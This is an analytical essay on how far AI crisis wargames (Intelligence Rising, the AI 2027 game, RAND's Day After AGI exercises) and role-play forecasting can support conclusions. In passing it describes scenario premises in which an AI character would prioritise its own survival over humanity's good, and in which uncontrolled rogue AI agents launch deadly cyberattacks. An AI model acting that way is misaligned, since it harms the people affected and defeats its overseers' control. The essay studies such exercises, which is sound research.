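# Wargames and tabletop exercises as evidence about AI futures: how valid they are

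## What these games are and how conclusions are drawn from them

A wargame is an exercise in which people take opposing or interacting roles in a scenario and their decisions change what happens next. A tabletop exercise is a looser format in which participants in assigned roles talk through their response to an unfolding scenario, often with few formal rules. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), modern wargaming began in Prussia in the 1820s, when von Reiswitz and his son, both officers, wrote instructions for playing out tactical manoeuvres. The chief of the Prussian General Staff saw the game in 1824 and introduced it to the army, and other countries soon copied it.

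Since about 2020, researchers, governments and AI companies have used wargames and tabletop exercises to explore crises that mostly have not happened yet, such as a race between states to build more capable AI, or a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. The organisers then report what the players did and often recommend what governments should do. Drawing conclusions from a game means inferring how states, firms and AI systems would behave from how a dozen people behaved at a table, and that inference may or may not be sound.

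### How a game runs

The AI researcher Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes an afternoon spent playing one of these games. About twelve people sat around a conference table. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one man represented everyone who works on AI safety. Adler decided what an AI system would do. Each player pursued their character's goals.

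Before play begins, the designers write a scenario that sets the date, the state of the technology, and who is ahead of whom. The parts that stay fixed whatever the players do are called the scenario premises. In Adler's game, the main premise was that the AI's abilities grew at the rate set out in *AI 2027*, a forecast in which AI systems speed up AI research and surpass humans by the end of 2027. The designers left other things to chance. Adler rolled dice for his character's values and got an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good if it had to choose.

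The games proceed in turns. In Adler's game, each turn lasted half an hour and represented a few months of game time. During a turn, the players talk, bargain, and state what their characters do.

Organisers can also introduce events of their own, which wargamers call injects. In an exercise described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), players ran a government whose own subsidised AI model, the fictional FlowGPT, had become a tool for criminal hackers. In the second turn, the organisers introduced an equally capable rival model with few safeguards and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that anyone could download. This made any leverage the government had over FlowGPT's developer irrelevant. Injects are one source of what NATO's wargaming handbook calls friction, the resistance that makes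 decisions hard. Friction can also come from an active opponent, scarce resources, negotiation or incomplete information.

Someone or something then has to decide what the players' actions cause, a step called adjudication. NATO lists four ways of doing it: an expert can rule on the outcome, the players can argue until they agree on one, a computer model can calculate it, or rules written in advance can determine it. In many games the adjudicator is also the facilitator, who guides play, introduces events and keeps time. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance used the title *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise* to advertise a 2026 session of the game Adler played. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice where the outcome is uncertain. The result becomes the starting point for the next turn.

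Most games end with a debrief, in which the players step out of their roles and review what they did. In the exercises that Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues ran at RAND, an American research organisation, the facilitator asks participants to judge their own first responses (*Infinite Potential*, 2025). Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it. A run is one complete playing of a game by one group. An after-action report is the organisers' written account of one or more runs.

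### Kinds of game

The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that wargaming has no single accepted definition. According to NATO's handbook, a wargame needs people making decisions, friction, and consequences to which those people must respond. A scripted tabletop exercise lacks such consequences. Its organisers write the second turn beforehand, so decisions in the first turn cannot change it, and the main product is the discussion.

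An event's label is not a reliable guide to its type. Adler's game is called a tabletop exercise, but the players' actions decide how it ends, so it is a wargame by the definition above. RAND uses "game" and "exercise" for the same series. NATO reserves "exercise" for events that mostly test whether people follow their training, plans and procedures, and it accepts a discussion with no formal adjudication (a "seminar" game) as a wargame.

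Games differ in how tightly the rules bind the adjudicator, and NATO places them on a scale. Simulations and the *rigid Kriegsspiel* are at the strict end, where mathematical tables determine what happens. In a *free Kriegsspiel*, an expert or a panel decides. Matrix games are looser still, with the players agreeing on how likely an action is to succeed, and seminar games are the loosest. In a rule-bound game, the same move has the same result, or at least the same odds, whoever is in charge. A free-form game lets players try things that no designer thought of, but it relies on someone's judgement of what would follow. Most real games combine fixed rules with judgement.

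Games also differ in purpose. NATO distinguishes learning games, in which players learn by making decisions, from analytic games, in which other people learn from those decisions. A learning game succeeds if the players leave better prepared, even if real officials would choose differently. The same game can serve both purposes, but the UK handbook cites 1966 advice from Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College to choose one as the primary aim.

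Goldblum and Reddie (2023), in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, divide wargames differently, into teaching, exploration and analysis. An exploratory game gives knowledgeable people a problem to see which facts and resources matter. They place much traditional defence wargaming in this category and complain that people often mistake it for analysis. Analytic games, in their much stricter sense, test a stated hypothesis. The designers run the game repeatedly, with and without the factor under study, hold the other conditions constant, and assign players to the two versions at random. NATO uses the term more broadly, for almost any game that assesses a plan or explores a question. The published AI games are analytic, if at all, only in NATO's broader sense.

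### Three AI games

*Intelligence Rising* came out of a collaboration between researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State. In the standard set-up, four teams play the United States, China and two technology companies, named as Alphabet and Tencent in the players' briefing, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), all teams move at once, and each takes two policy actions per turn. A technology tree, a chart showing which advances lead to which others, governs what teams can develop. If a team tries something the rules don't cover, the facilitator decides the outcome, so the game combines fixed rules with the facilitator's judgment. The *Intelligence Rising* page of CSER, the Cambridge centre that hosts the project, describes a shift from open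 role-play to codified rules, across five versions for different audiences. A session takes about four hours and usually has eight to twelve players. The 2024 paper covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, nearly 200 hours of play, which were run mainly for teaching.

The second game, in which Adler played the AI, belongs to the AI Futures Project, the non-profit forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*. According to the group's *About Us* page, the game takes four hours and eight to fourteen people, and has been run more than 30 times. Play starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms any human programmer and China has stolen a copy. The 2026 session in Montréal started in January 2028, with an AI that can do the work of a remote employee. From there the players go through takeoff, the period in which AI goes from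 roughly human level to far beyond it (a fast takeoff lasts months, a slow one years). They play the US government, China, a leading AI company's management and its safety team, the press and public, and the AIs. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The group runs the game to inform its own thinking and that of its guests. In *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, it also sought a developer for a version in which language models would play the other characters, with the eventual goal of reaching millions of people.

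The games in RAND's "Day After AGI" series are shorter and more tightly scripted. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is by one common definition an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour, two-turn session for ten to sixteen people that requires no preparation. The participants play the principals of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them at the start of each turn. In the scenario called Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in game time, the players learn that AI agents no one controls are responsible. All the participants are on the same side. No one plays China or the AI, and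 the scenario determines what both of them do.

Smith and colleagues report on four runs of Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion report with the same main title, covers six runs of another scenario, Two Moonshots. These ten are among hundreds in total, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page. The games' stated aim is to find out which questions officials would need answered in such a crisis, and which capabilities and ready-made plans they would wish they had.

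### Who is playing now

Governments outside the United States have taken up the RAND format. In the FlowGPT exercises, which Shamir and colleagues published in July 2026, groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played members of a cabinet, once each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed the exercises with the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. Shamir and colleagues used them to draw up a list of priorities for real governments, including agreed thresholds for calling an AI incident a national crisis, and technical staff who can evaluate a model without relying on its developer.

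AI companies are doing something similar in private. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms are gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The event they have in mind is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI confirmed that it holds "preparedness exercises" and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable; Anthropic declined to comment. Curi mentions no roles, turns or adjudicators, so some of this may be ordinary scenario planning and not strictly wargaming. The planners do work from recognisable premises, for instance that Democrats in Congress would move fast to shut AI down. The companies already have a use for this planning, because they want to shape the laws that politicians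 would reach for after a first disaster.

### Four kinds of validity

People who call a game "valid" can mean several things.

Internal validity concerns whether a difference between runs of a game was caused by the factor to which the analyst attributes it. Suppose that players with AI decision-support software escalate a nuclear crisis more often than players without it. The conclusion that the software increased escalation is internally valid if the software caused the difference, rather than, say, the players who had it being more hawkish.

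A game has external validity if what happened in it holds for the real situation it represents. If the players for Washington and Beijing agree to pause AI development, for example, would the two governments do the same?

Ecological validity is the degree to which a game's setting and task resemble those of the real decision. It is low when players have two hours in a seminar room and a one-page brief, while the real decision-makers would have a week in the White House and an intelligence service on call.

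Predictive validity is how often a method's results match what later happens. For example, one could list twenty outcomes that seemed likely based on AI games run in 2025, then count how many had happened by 2030.

A game can have one of these without the others. A well-controlled experiment on students may identify a cause that does not influence ministers, while a single game played in a faithful replica of the White House Situation Room cannot isolate a cause.

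### From the game to the world

RAND's reports show most clearly how conclusions are drawn from play. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare notes from several runs to find the issues that decisions depended on. In Robot Insurgency, decisions depended heavily on who the participants thought had launched the attack. They wanted to confront China if they thought it was responsible, but needed its help if they thought the attacker was a rogue AI. Smith and colleagues therefore conclude that the ability to trace an AI-enabled attack quickly deserves attention before any such crisis. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rely more on memory and experience, describing patterns that facilitators saw recur over four years of games.

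Organisers tend to be careful about what they claim for these exercises. RAND's Rich Girven writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Yet he also writes that each run "adds data" to a growing empirical base on how people reason about AI policy. Data about how people reason is hard to separate from expectations about what they will do.

The boldest inference from a game is that what happened in it is likely to happen in reality. The AI Futures Project, for example, notes that runs of its game always feature cyberattacks. The group does not turn that into a probability, but a reader could easily conclude that a real race to build superhuman AI will probably bring cyberattacks too. That conclusion may well be true on other grounds, but drawing it from the game alone requires eight premises.

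1. The players resemble the real actors. Whoever plays the president has roughly the knowledge, aims and habits of mind that a president would bring to the decision.
2. The AI role behaves as advanced AI would. If the AI launches the attack, then a real system of that ability and with those goals would launch it too.
3. People play as they would act. A player who orders a cyberattack at the table would also order it in office, with lives and a career at risk.
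4. Adjudication mirrors the world. When the facilitator rules that the attack has worked, a real one would have had about the same chance of working.
5. The scenario premises hold. Somebody does build the AI with which the game opens, the theft does take place, and progress is as fast as the designers assumed.
6. The format can contain what matters. Anything that would encourage or prevent the attack in reality, including slow things like legislation, fits into a few hours and a dozen seats.
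7. There are enough runs. "Always" has to rest on a number of playings large enough to rule out coincidence.
8. The report is accurate. The attacks took place in play as the written account has them, and the authors have not kept the striking runs and dropped the dull ones.

The conclusion depends on all the premises together, so strengthening one does not make up for weakness in another. Running a game thirty times does not make its players more like presidents, and recruiting former cabinet secretaries does not help the person who has to imagine how a superintelligence would act. Predictive validity offers a partial alternative to this argument, because researchers can check a method's past results against events without settling why it succeeded or failed. Even if a premise fails, a game may still serve the more modest purpose of raising a possibility that nobody in the room had considered.

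## Possibilities, hypotheses and forecasts

Raising a possibility takes far less evidence than making a forecast, and people who disagree about the value of games often have different claims in mind. Suppose in one AI game the players for China fall behind and respond by sabotaging American data centres. An observer might conclude that China could do this, that researchers should look into the possibility, that China would do it if it fell behind, or that China will probably do it.

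### Four kinds of claim

A possibility claim is only that something can happen. A single run can support it, even if the players don't resemble Chinese leaders very closely. But each step has to be feasible in reality. For example, saboteurs must be able to reach the data centres, and a real attack must be able to do as much damage as it did in the game. Experts have to check these steps outside the game. If one step proves impossible, sabotage can't happen that way, though it may still be possible in other ways.

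A priority claim is a claim that something is worth investigating before other things. Because almost anything is possible, the event must also be reasonably probable or very harmful, and research must have some chance of teaching people more about it. A game can help support a priority claim if it brings up something experienced people had missed, or if the players' decisions keep depending on a question none of them can answer.

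A conditional claim says what would happen in stated circumstances, for instance that China would resort to sabotage if it were a year behind and knew it. The claim does not depend on whether China will in fact fall behind. A game can support it only if the players decide roughly as Chinese leaders would and the adjudicator gives their moves realistic results. To say that falling behind caused the sabotage, the analyst also needs runs in which China is level or ahead, since the players might have chosen sabotage anyway.

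To forecast that sabotage is likely, a forecaster needs the claim that it is likely under the game's conditions, the probability that those conditions will come about, and some allowance for sabotage that happens for other reasons. Playing the game cannot establish the probability of the conditions, because the designers chose them.

Organisers do not always say which kind of claim they are making. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that *Intelligence Rising* is meant to explore plausible AI futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk. They also hope their insights will help people drawing up strategies and policies, and they cite earlier work that found games to be among the most feasible techniques for "anticipating" AI futures. Exploring futures requires only possibility claims, but anticipating them could mean making any of the four kinds of claim.

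### The case that games only generate hypotheses

The best-known argument for games comes from Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped to develop nuclear crisis games for the Kennedy administration. In RAND's *How Can Gaming Help Test Your Theory?* (2016), the wargaming researcher Yuna Huh Wong quotes his observation that no person, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". An analyst working alone can examine only the possibilities that come to mind. An opponent will think of others, and has a reason to use them. This is a strong reason to play games, but it doesn't help estimate how likely the possibilities they reveal are.

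Schelling had defended crisis games long before that. In 1964 he, Robert Levine and William Jones debated the games' strengths and weaknesses in drafts they circulated through RAND's internal mail. According to a blog post, *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine thought the issues were still relevant when he republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling and Jones, 1991).

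Wong says that a wargame cannot prove a theory, because too many things vary at once for anyone to isolate a cause, and no game includes every factor that matters in reality. The same people can also play the same game twice and get different results, for reasons that nobody fully understands. A computer model can also vary from run to run, but its programmers can trace why. Wong adds that sponsors often want a particular result, and that people hostile to an idea are seldom invited to the game that examines it.

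Wong does think that a game can help to disprove a theory. If players follow a believable path to an outcome that the theory rules out, the theory may be wrong. This works best against theories that something never happens. Many theories are about what usually happens, and one exception does not disprove them. Wong also does not address why players' choices should count against a theory if they are too unlike real ones to count in its favour, and it is hard to see why they should.

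Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, reaches a similar position from a different argument. Rubel, who then chaired the wargaming department at the US Naval War College, takes his definition of a wargame from Peter Perla, who wrote a standard book on the subject. In that definition too, players' decisions shape events, so what happens in a run depends partly on who is playing, and a different choice in the first turn could have changed everything after it.

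Rubel calls the knowledge that comes from such a process "indicative". At best, it points to possibilities and some potential links between causes and effects, and people have to apply judgement before using it. Engineers, he says, can be very confident in their calculations for a bridge. Pollsters can be less confident in a sample, and a game theorist's answer holds only within the choices open to the opponent. The results of a wargame are more conditional still, because so many variables affect a war, including some that the designers left out.

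Rubel justifies using such a loose method by drawing on John Hanley, who described wargaming as a weakly structured tool for weakly structured problems, meaning those that people understand too poorly to define precisely. Smith and colleagues give much the same reason for RAND's AI exercises. Nobody yet knows which factors will matter most in a crisis involving artificial general intelligence, so they use games to find out how the problem is structured.

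Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, quotes the economist Martin Shubik's distinction between forecasting and contingency planning. A forecaster may care only about being right, even about something unimportant, while a planner wants to know what is worth preparing for. Brewer thought planners could use games to learn which events matter, how they might interact and what range of outcomes is feasible. He thought games generally could not identify the single most likely outcome, with its date and size.

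Planning can also make a forecast wrong. Officials who see a disaster in a game may take steps to prevent it, and if they succeed, the game will look like a bad prediction. Rubel makes the related point that there would be no reason to play if decisions could not change events.

Some of what people learn from games is true whether or not the imagined events ever happen. In one homeland security game that Rubel describes, a state's emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally after a disaster and could not just expect it to arrive. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises exposed real uncertainty among participants, who wanted to protect vulnerable infrastructure but had little idea which systems to put first. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

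### The case that games can test theories

The political scientists Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) argue in *Wargaming for International Relations Research* that scholars can use games to test theories as well as develop them, especially theories about rare events. One example is the use of nuclear weapons in a crisis, for which there is very little data. The usual alternative in such fields is a survey experiment, in which people read about an imaginary crisis and say what they would do.

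The article reviewed in Tecott's *Article Review 157* (2022) argues mainly that games have greater ecological validity than surveys, and it gives four reasons. Games are more immersive, and elite players resemble real decision-makers more closely than typical survey respondents do. Players also deal with other people, as leaders do, and live with the consequences of their earlier decisions.

Tecott, who taught at the Naval War College, admires the article but objects that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough to support conclusions about the world. When a decision could destroy cities and kill millions, she considers it "a leap" to assume that players think as leaders would under that strain. Even if players did, their behaviour might be specific to the game's opening scenario, and they may portray a foreign adversary badly. She advises scholars not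 to use games for questions that real-world data can answer.

Comparing two versions of a game avoids part of this problem. Suppose researchers run a crisis many times and give half the groups an AI adviser. If the players are somewhat more cautious than real leaders, that caution affects both halves, and the difference between them may still be informative. More frequent escalation in the groups with the adviser would be evidence that it makes escalation more likely, but would not show how likely escalation is in a real crisis. The comparison fails if the artificial setting changes how people respond to the adviser itself, for instance if players trust it only because nobody will die when it is wrong.

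Tecott also criticises the article for claiming too little. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise designers to aim for "realism, not prediction", and recommend games for explaining outcomes more than for predicting them. She asks what realism is for, if not to let researchers learn how people would behave outside the game. Knowing what causes a behaviour makes it easier to predict, at least probabilistically. She suggests that a well-designed experimental game, played many times, should let scholars revise their estimates of how one factor affects another.

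Rubel makes a similar concession. He insists that a game can never be truly predictive, because chance and countless small events influence any war, but he also holds that valid knowledge is predictive to the extent that it helps people choose better in future situations. The two sides therefore disagree less than it may seem, since both accept that one run cannot forecast a crisis and that play has some bearing on what would happen in a real one.

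### Why some hypotheses come before others

The strict position that games yield hypotheses, but no evidence about whether they are true, is hard to apply when someone has to decide what to do next. A group of novelists could list a hundred possible AI disasters in an afternoon. If the events of a game have no bearing on probability, there is no obvious reason to study them before the novelists' list.

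Organisers treat what happens in a game as evidence of what is likely. RAND's analysts, for example, look for recurring issues, which would be of little interest if the analysts did not take recurrence as a sign that real officials would face the same issues. This practice goes beyond the strict position, whose defenders could consistently say that the game supplies the idea and experts then judge its probability by other means.

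After-action reports also tend to end with recommendations for governments. Smith and colleagues put off judging which policies are best until they have enough runs of a scenario to identify trends. In the meantime, they list capabilities that "may be worthy of development", such as a way to shut down selected robots and vehicles during an attack. Because money spent on such a capability is not available for anything else, even a tentative recommendation implies that the danger is probable enough to justify the cost.

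An event can be probable enough to prepare for even if it is unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that a shutdown plan costs $10 million and would prevent $20 billion of damage if an attack came. On money alone, the plan is worth having if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 2,000, so a government needs some reason to put the chance above that level. In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross accept that games cannot predict the future but recommend them for studying unlikely events with very serious consequences. Whether it makes sense to prepare for such an event can depend on whether its chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 200,000.

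Some recommendations depend less on which threat is likely. Participants in Robot Insurgency looked for "no-regret" measures, which they would want regardless of who had launched the attack, such as stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure. To adopt that measure, an official needs to know only that the combined risk from China, terrorists and a rogue AI is large enough, not which of them is the most likely attacker.

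### How much a result should change a belief

Bayes' theorem gives the size of the change. It starts from a prior, the probability a person gives to a hypothesis before seeing the result. It then compares the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true with its probability if the hypothesis is false. These two probabilities are called likelihoods. The numbers in the following example are invented.

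Suppose an analyst gives a 50% prior to the hypothesis that the United States and China would race to build superhuman AI. She thinks a race would appear in 90% of games if the real countries would race, and in 70% if they would not, because competitive players and a scenario about rivalry tend to produce one anyway. She then watches one game, in which the players race.

In 50 of 100 hypothetical worlds in her position, the real countries would race, and the players race in 45 of those. In the other 50 the real countries would not race, but the players still race in 35. She is therefore in one of the 80 worlds where the players raced, and the hypothesis is true in 45 of them, so its probability has risen from 50% to only 56%.

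Now suppose that the players for the two governments do something few people expected and let each other's inspectors into their most important data centres. The hypothesis this time is that the real governments would agree to this in the same circumstances, again with a prior of 50%. The analyst thinks that such a deal would appear in 40% of games if the hypothesis were true and in only 5% if it were false. The same calculation gives

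0.5 × 0.40 / (0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.89.

One game has raised the probability from 50% to 89%.

The difference comes from the ratio between the two likelihoods, which is about 1.3 for the race and 8 for the inspections. A result that everyone expects whichever hypothesis is true is weak evidence, though its absence can be stronger evidence. If the players in the first game had not raced, the analyst's estimate would have fallen from 50% to 25%. Likewise, the cyberattacks in every run of the AI Futures Project's game are weak evidence, and a run without any would be more informative. Play opens just after China has stolen an American AI, so most players would expect more hacking to follow.

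A surprising move is not necessarily evidence, however. A player who misreads the rules may surprise everyone, but the mistake is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability should not change. Nor should it change because of events that the designers wrote into the scenario. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The pandemic featured in all ten because it was part of the scenario, which is not evidence that one will happen.

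Saying that games provide only hypotheses means saying that the likelihood ratio is always exactly 1. This is true of many results, but it is a strong claim to make about all of them.

Crisis games in the early 1960s surprised one American participant, who told the broadcaster WGBH that he had expected it to be easy to push players to the brink of nuclear war. His first game concentrated on the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because the organisers thought a war in Europe would quickly turn nuclear. Over many games, almost nothing happened there. The control team fed both sides false information to provoke them, but this rarely worked. He hoped these results suggested that "real escalation is hard to get going".

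The more likely players were to hold back when real leaders would not, the less the result supports that hope. Rubel thinks that players are usually more aggressive than they would be in reality, and if so, restraint is harder to dismiss as a product of the game. But the participant offered another explanation, that the American officials were cautious people who assumed Soviet leaders were cautious too. They would then have played a restrained Soviet side even if the real leaders in Moscow were reckless. The games were therefore better evidence about American officials than about a crisis between the two countries, and the participant was more confident in his narrower conclusion about the officials.

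The calculation can also include doubts about a game's validity. Suppose the analyst thinks there is an even chance that her game is useless on the question of inspections, in which case a deal would appear in 20% of runs whatever the real governments would do. Averaging that with her earlier figures gives likelihoods of 30% and 12.5%, and the probability rises to 71% instead of 89%. She should therefore change her mind less when she doubts the method, but ignore the result only if she is certain the game is useless. Better likelihoods would have to come from experience. For instance, researchers could have people role-play conflicts whose real outcomes the researchers already know, and count how often the role-played outcomes match the real ones.

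## How well role-playing predicts decisions in conflicts

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, Green (2002) compared three ways of predicting the decisions that ended six real conflicts. Groups made up mostly of university students read descriptions of the conflicts and acted them out. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, read the same descriptions and predicted the decisions. Other students did the same with no particular method, which forecasters call unaided judgement. The role-play groups reached the real decision 64% of the time. The game theorists picked it 37% of the time and the other students 28%, compared with 27% expected from choosing at random among the listed options.

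The method is now called simulated interaction. Groups representing the parties to a specific conflict meet and play it out, and their final decision serves as the forecast. This is much simpler than most wargames. A session lasts about an hour and needs no adjudicator, because the outcome is whatever the parties decide.

### The nurses' dispute

One of the six conflicts was a pay dispute in New Zealand, where nurses had gone on strike because management was offering them a much smaller rise than it had given to intensive care nurses and junior doctors. Green interviewed negotiators from both sides and wrote a short description of the dispute. After the real settlement, some of the union's team role-played the dispute using his materials, and the principal negotiator thought the description fair and accurate.

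Each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator. The players read their own roles before the description of the dispute. They put on name badges, introduced themselves in character and arranged a meeting, while the mediator waited elsewhere. If the two sides had not settled after 30 minutes, they had to accept mediation. The rule reflected similar pressure from a new employment law in the real dispute. Players could improvise as long as they stayed in character and did not contradict the description.

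Before they started, the players saw a list of three possible outcomes. At the end, each player marked the one the group had reached, or would have reached with more time. Of the 22 groups, 18 chose the real outcome, a compromise. This was one of the easier conflicts to predict, since 68% of the students who only read the material also expected a compromise, as did half of the game theorists.

### Results by conflict

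The game theorists' 37% average depended heavily on the Panalba case, in which a drug company's board had to decide whether to keep selling a drug that regulators wanted off the market. The game theorists were right 84% of the time and the role-players 76%. The role-players all played board members, and nobody played the regulators or the patients. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, a commentary in the same journal issue, left Panalba out because the opposing parties never met. This reduced the game theorists' average to 28%, about the same as chance, and the role-players' average to 61%. The exclusion is well justified, but it also removes the only case in which the role-players were less accurate than the game theorists.

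Other commentators, including Paul Goodwin, suggested that game theorists might do better on some types of conflict than on others. In response, Green (2005) looked for the types that game theorists had tried to forecast and added three conflicts of those types (*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*). With Panalba dropped, there were eight conflicts in total. The figures below are the percentages of correct forecasts.

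| Conflict | Chance | Students, unaided | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists occupy a museum to demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players demand 55% of revenue | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker asks a supermarket chain to sell its goods | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Hostile bid for a US telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steelmaker considers buying new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
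| Employee contests the grading of her job | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Simulated interaction had the best score in every row, but a single run was wrong more than a third of the time. The most common result of many runs was right for seven of the eight conflicts, compared with three for the game theorists' most common answer. The exception was the museum occupation, where the government gave in to the artists but most role-playing groups settled for something less.

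These figures also give a rough idea of how much one run should change a belief. Suppose a conflict has four possible endings. A run reaches the real one about 62% of the time and, if the errors are spread evenly, each wrong one about 13% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 5, whereas it would be 1 if role-playing could supply only hypotheses. Someone who thought the four endings equally likely would raise the probability of the one reached in the run from 25% to 62%.

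### Why acting it out helps

Considering each party's point of view does not seem enough to explain why the role-players did well. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, tested this with the museum and supermarket conflicts. He gave 48 pairs of people the role descriptions and asked them to discuss the conflict from the decision-makers' perspective before predicting the result. Their predictions were almost identical to those of people who had not seen the roles.

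In *Role Thinking* (2011), Green and Armstrong tested the idea again on nine conflicts. They asked 27 postgraduates at a naval school, whom they counted as experts, and 103 second-year students to predict the decisions by thinking about how each party would see the situation. The experts were right 31% of the time and the students 33%, against 28% for chance. When groups of novices role-played the same conflicts with each other, they were right 60% of the time.

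Armstrong thinks the sequence of moves makes conflicts hard to predict. To predict how a negotiation will end, a forecaster has to guess the first offer and every reply after it, with uncertainty at each step. Role-players don't have to guess these moves because they make them. George Wright offered another explanation in his commentary on the 2002 paper, according to a blog summary, *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016). In his view, most people have experienced conflicts in their own lives, but they may only see how that experience applies to a strike or a takeover once they are in the middle of one. Neither explanation has much direct evidence.

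Talking to colleagues in the same role can change people's decisions, even without an opponent. Other researchers gave the Panalba case to 44 people individually and asked each to vote as a board member who could not attend the meeting. 39% voted to withdraw the drug. When people played the board together, no board withdrew it, and neither did the real company.

### Experts and analogies

Green and Armstrong asked 77 people with an interest in conflicts, including academics, police educators and professional mediators, how accurate they expected each method to be. The typical answer was 50% for game theorists, 40% for simulated interaction with novices and 30% for novices using their own judgement. Only the estimate for novices using their own judgement was about right.

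Expertise added little in these experiments. Game theorists with more than five years' experience did no better than those with less, and spending longer on a forecast did not help. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, found that experts in conflicts who used unaided judgement on the same eight conflicts were right 32% of the time, about the same as students. Wright suggests a reason in his commentary. He and a colleague had reviewed 20 studies of expert judgement and concluded that experts do well when a task is close to their professional experience and allows them to learn what good judgement is. Weather forecasters, for instance, find out every day whether they were right, but few people see enough strikes or takeovers to learn from them like this.

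Experts did better when they had to use their knowledge systematically. In a procedure called structured analogies, each expert lists similar past conflicts, rates their similarity to the new one, and matches their outcomes to its possible outcomes. The researchers then use the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. Green and Armstrong found that these forecasts were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogies unaided and had direct experience of the closest one. That is about as accurate as simulated interaction and requires no actors, but the 60% figure is based on a subset of only 97 forecasts.

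### Objections to the experiments

Green collected hundreds of forecasts, but they concern only eight conflicts, and repeated runs of the nurses' dispute are little help in judging accuracy on takeovers. The ranking of the methods is fairly secure for these cases. If simulated interaction and game theorists were equally accurate, the chance of simulated interaction winning all eight comparisons would be 1 in 256. Its accuracy on other conflicts is much less certain. Even if the eight were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval for its average accuracy would run from roughly 45% to 79%.

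The eight conflicts were not a random sample. Armstrong himself warns that researchers may pick past conflicts because their endings were surprising, which makes unaided judgement look bad. The results show signs of this, as students scored well below chance on the museum, football and supermarket conflicts, where few people expected the real decision. Without those three, the students' average rises to 43% and that of simulated interaction to 66%, so the advantage shrinks from 31 percentage points to 23, which is still large. Green ran a related check against the game theorists and found that simulated interaction removed nearly half of their errors on both the easier and the harder conflicts. This cannot rule out a bias shared by all eight, and he accepts that he may have favoured conflicts that were easy to find information about.

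The researchers also wrote the lists of possible decisions, and in six of the eight cases they did so after the conflict was over. A list written in hindsight is bound to include the actual decision, and it leaves out anything its author considers far-fetched. Scoring could also be a matter of opinion, since in the job-grading case two or perhaps three of the four options were at least partly right. Green therefore asked five people to rate how useful each option would have been as a forecast, from 0 to 10. Simulated interaction averaged 6.6, game theorists 4.3 and random choice 4.1, so the advantage of simulated interaction does not depend on counting only one option as correct.

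Knowing how a conflict ended might also have influenced how the researchers described it. But the game theorists and unaided students read the same descriptions, so any accidental hints should have helped them too. Green also had people with inside knowledge check some of the descriptions.

The football dispute is the best answer to the charge of hindsight. Armstrong's team wrote the description from reports published before negotiations began, and the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed his prediction of a strike in July 1982, before the players walked out. The accuracy of the role-plays in this case is less clear. Armstrong writes that 60% of them led to a strike. Green counts the same 60% as correct, but on a list that offered three lengths of strike, and only the longest was right. If the 60% includes strikes of any length, the game theorists did better at predicting whether the players would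 strike, since 88% of them expected it.

The experiments also may not have tested game theory at all. Green invited 558 game theorists, and 21 took part. He had students rate how much the theorists' explanations for their forecasts applied game theory, and the average score was 2.2 out of 10. Some who declined said their field was not meant to predict individual conflicts. These problems weaken any conclusion about game theory, but not the comparison between role-playing and chance.

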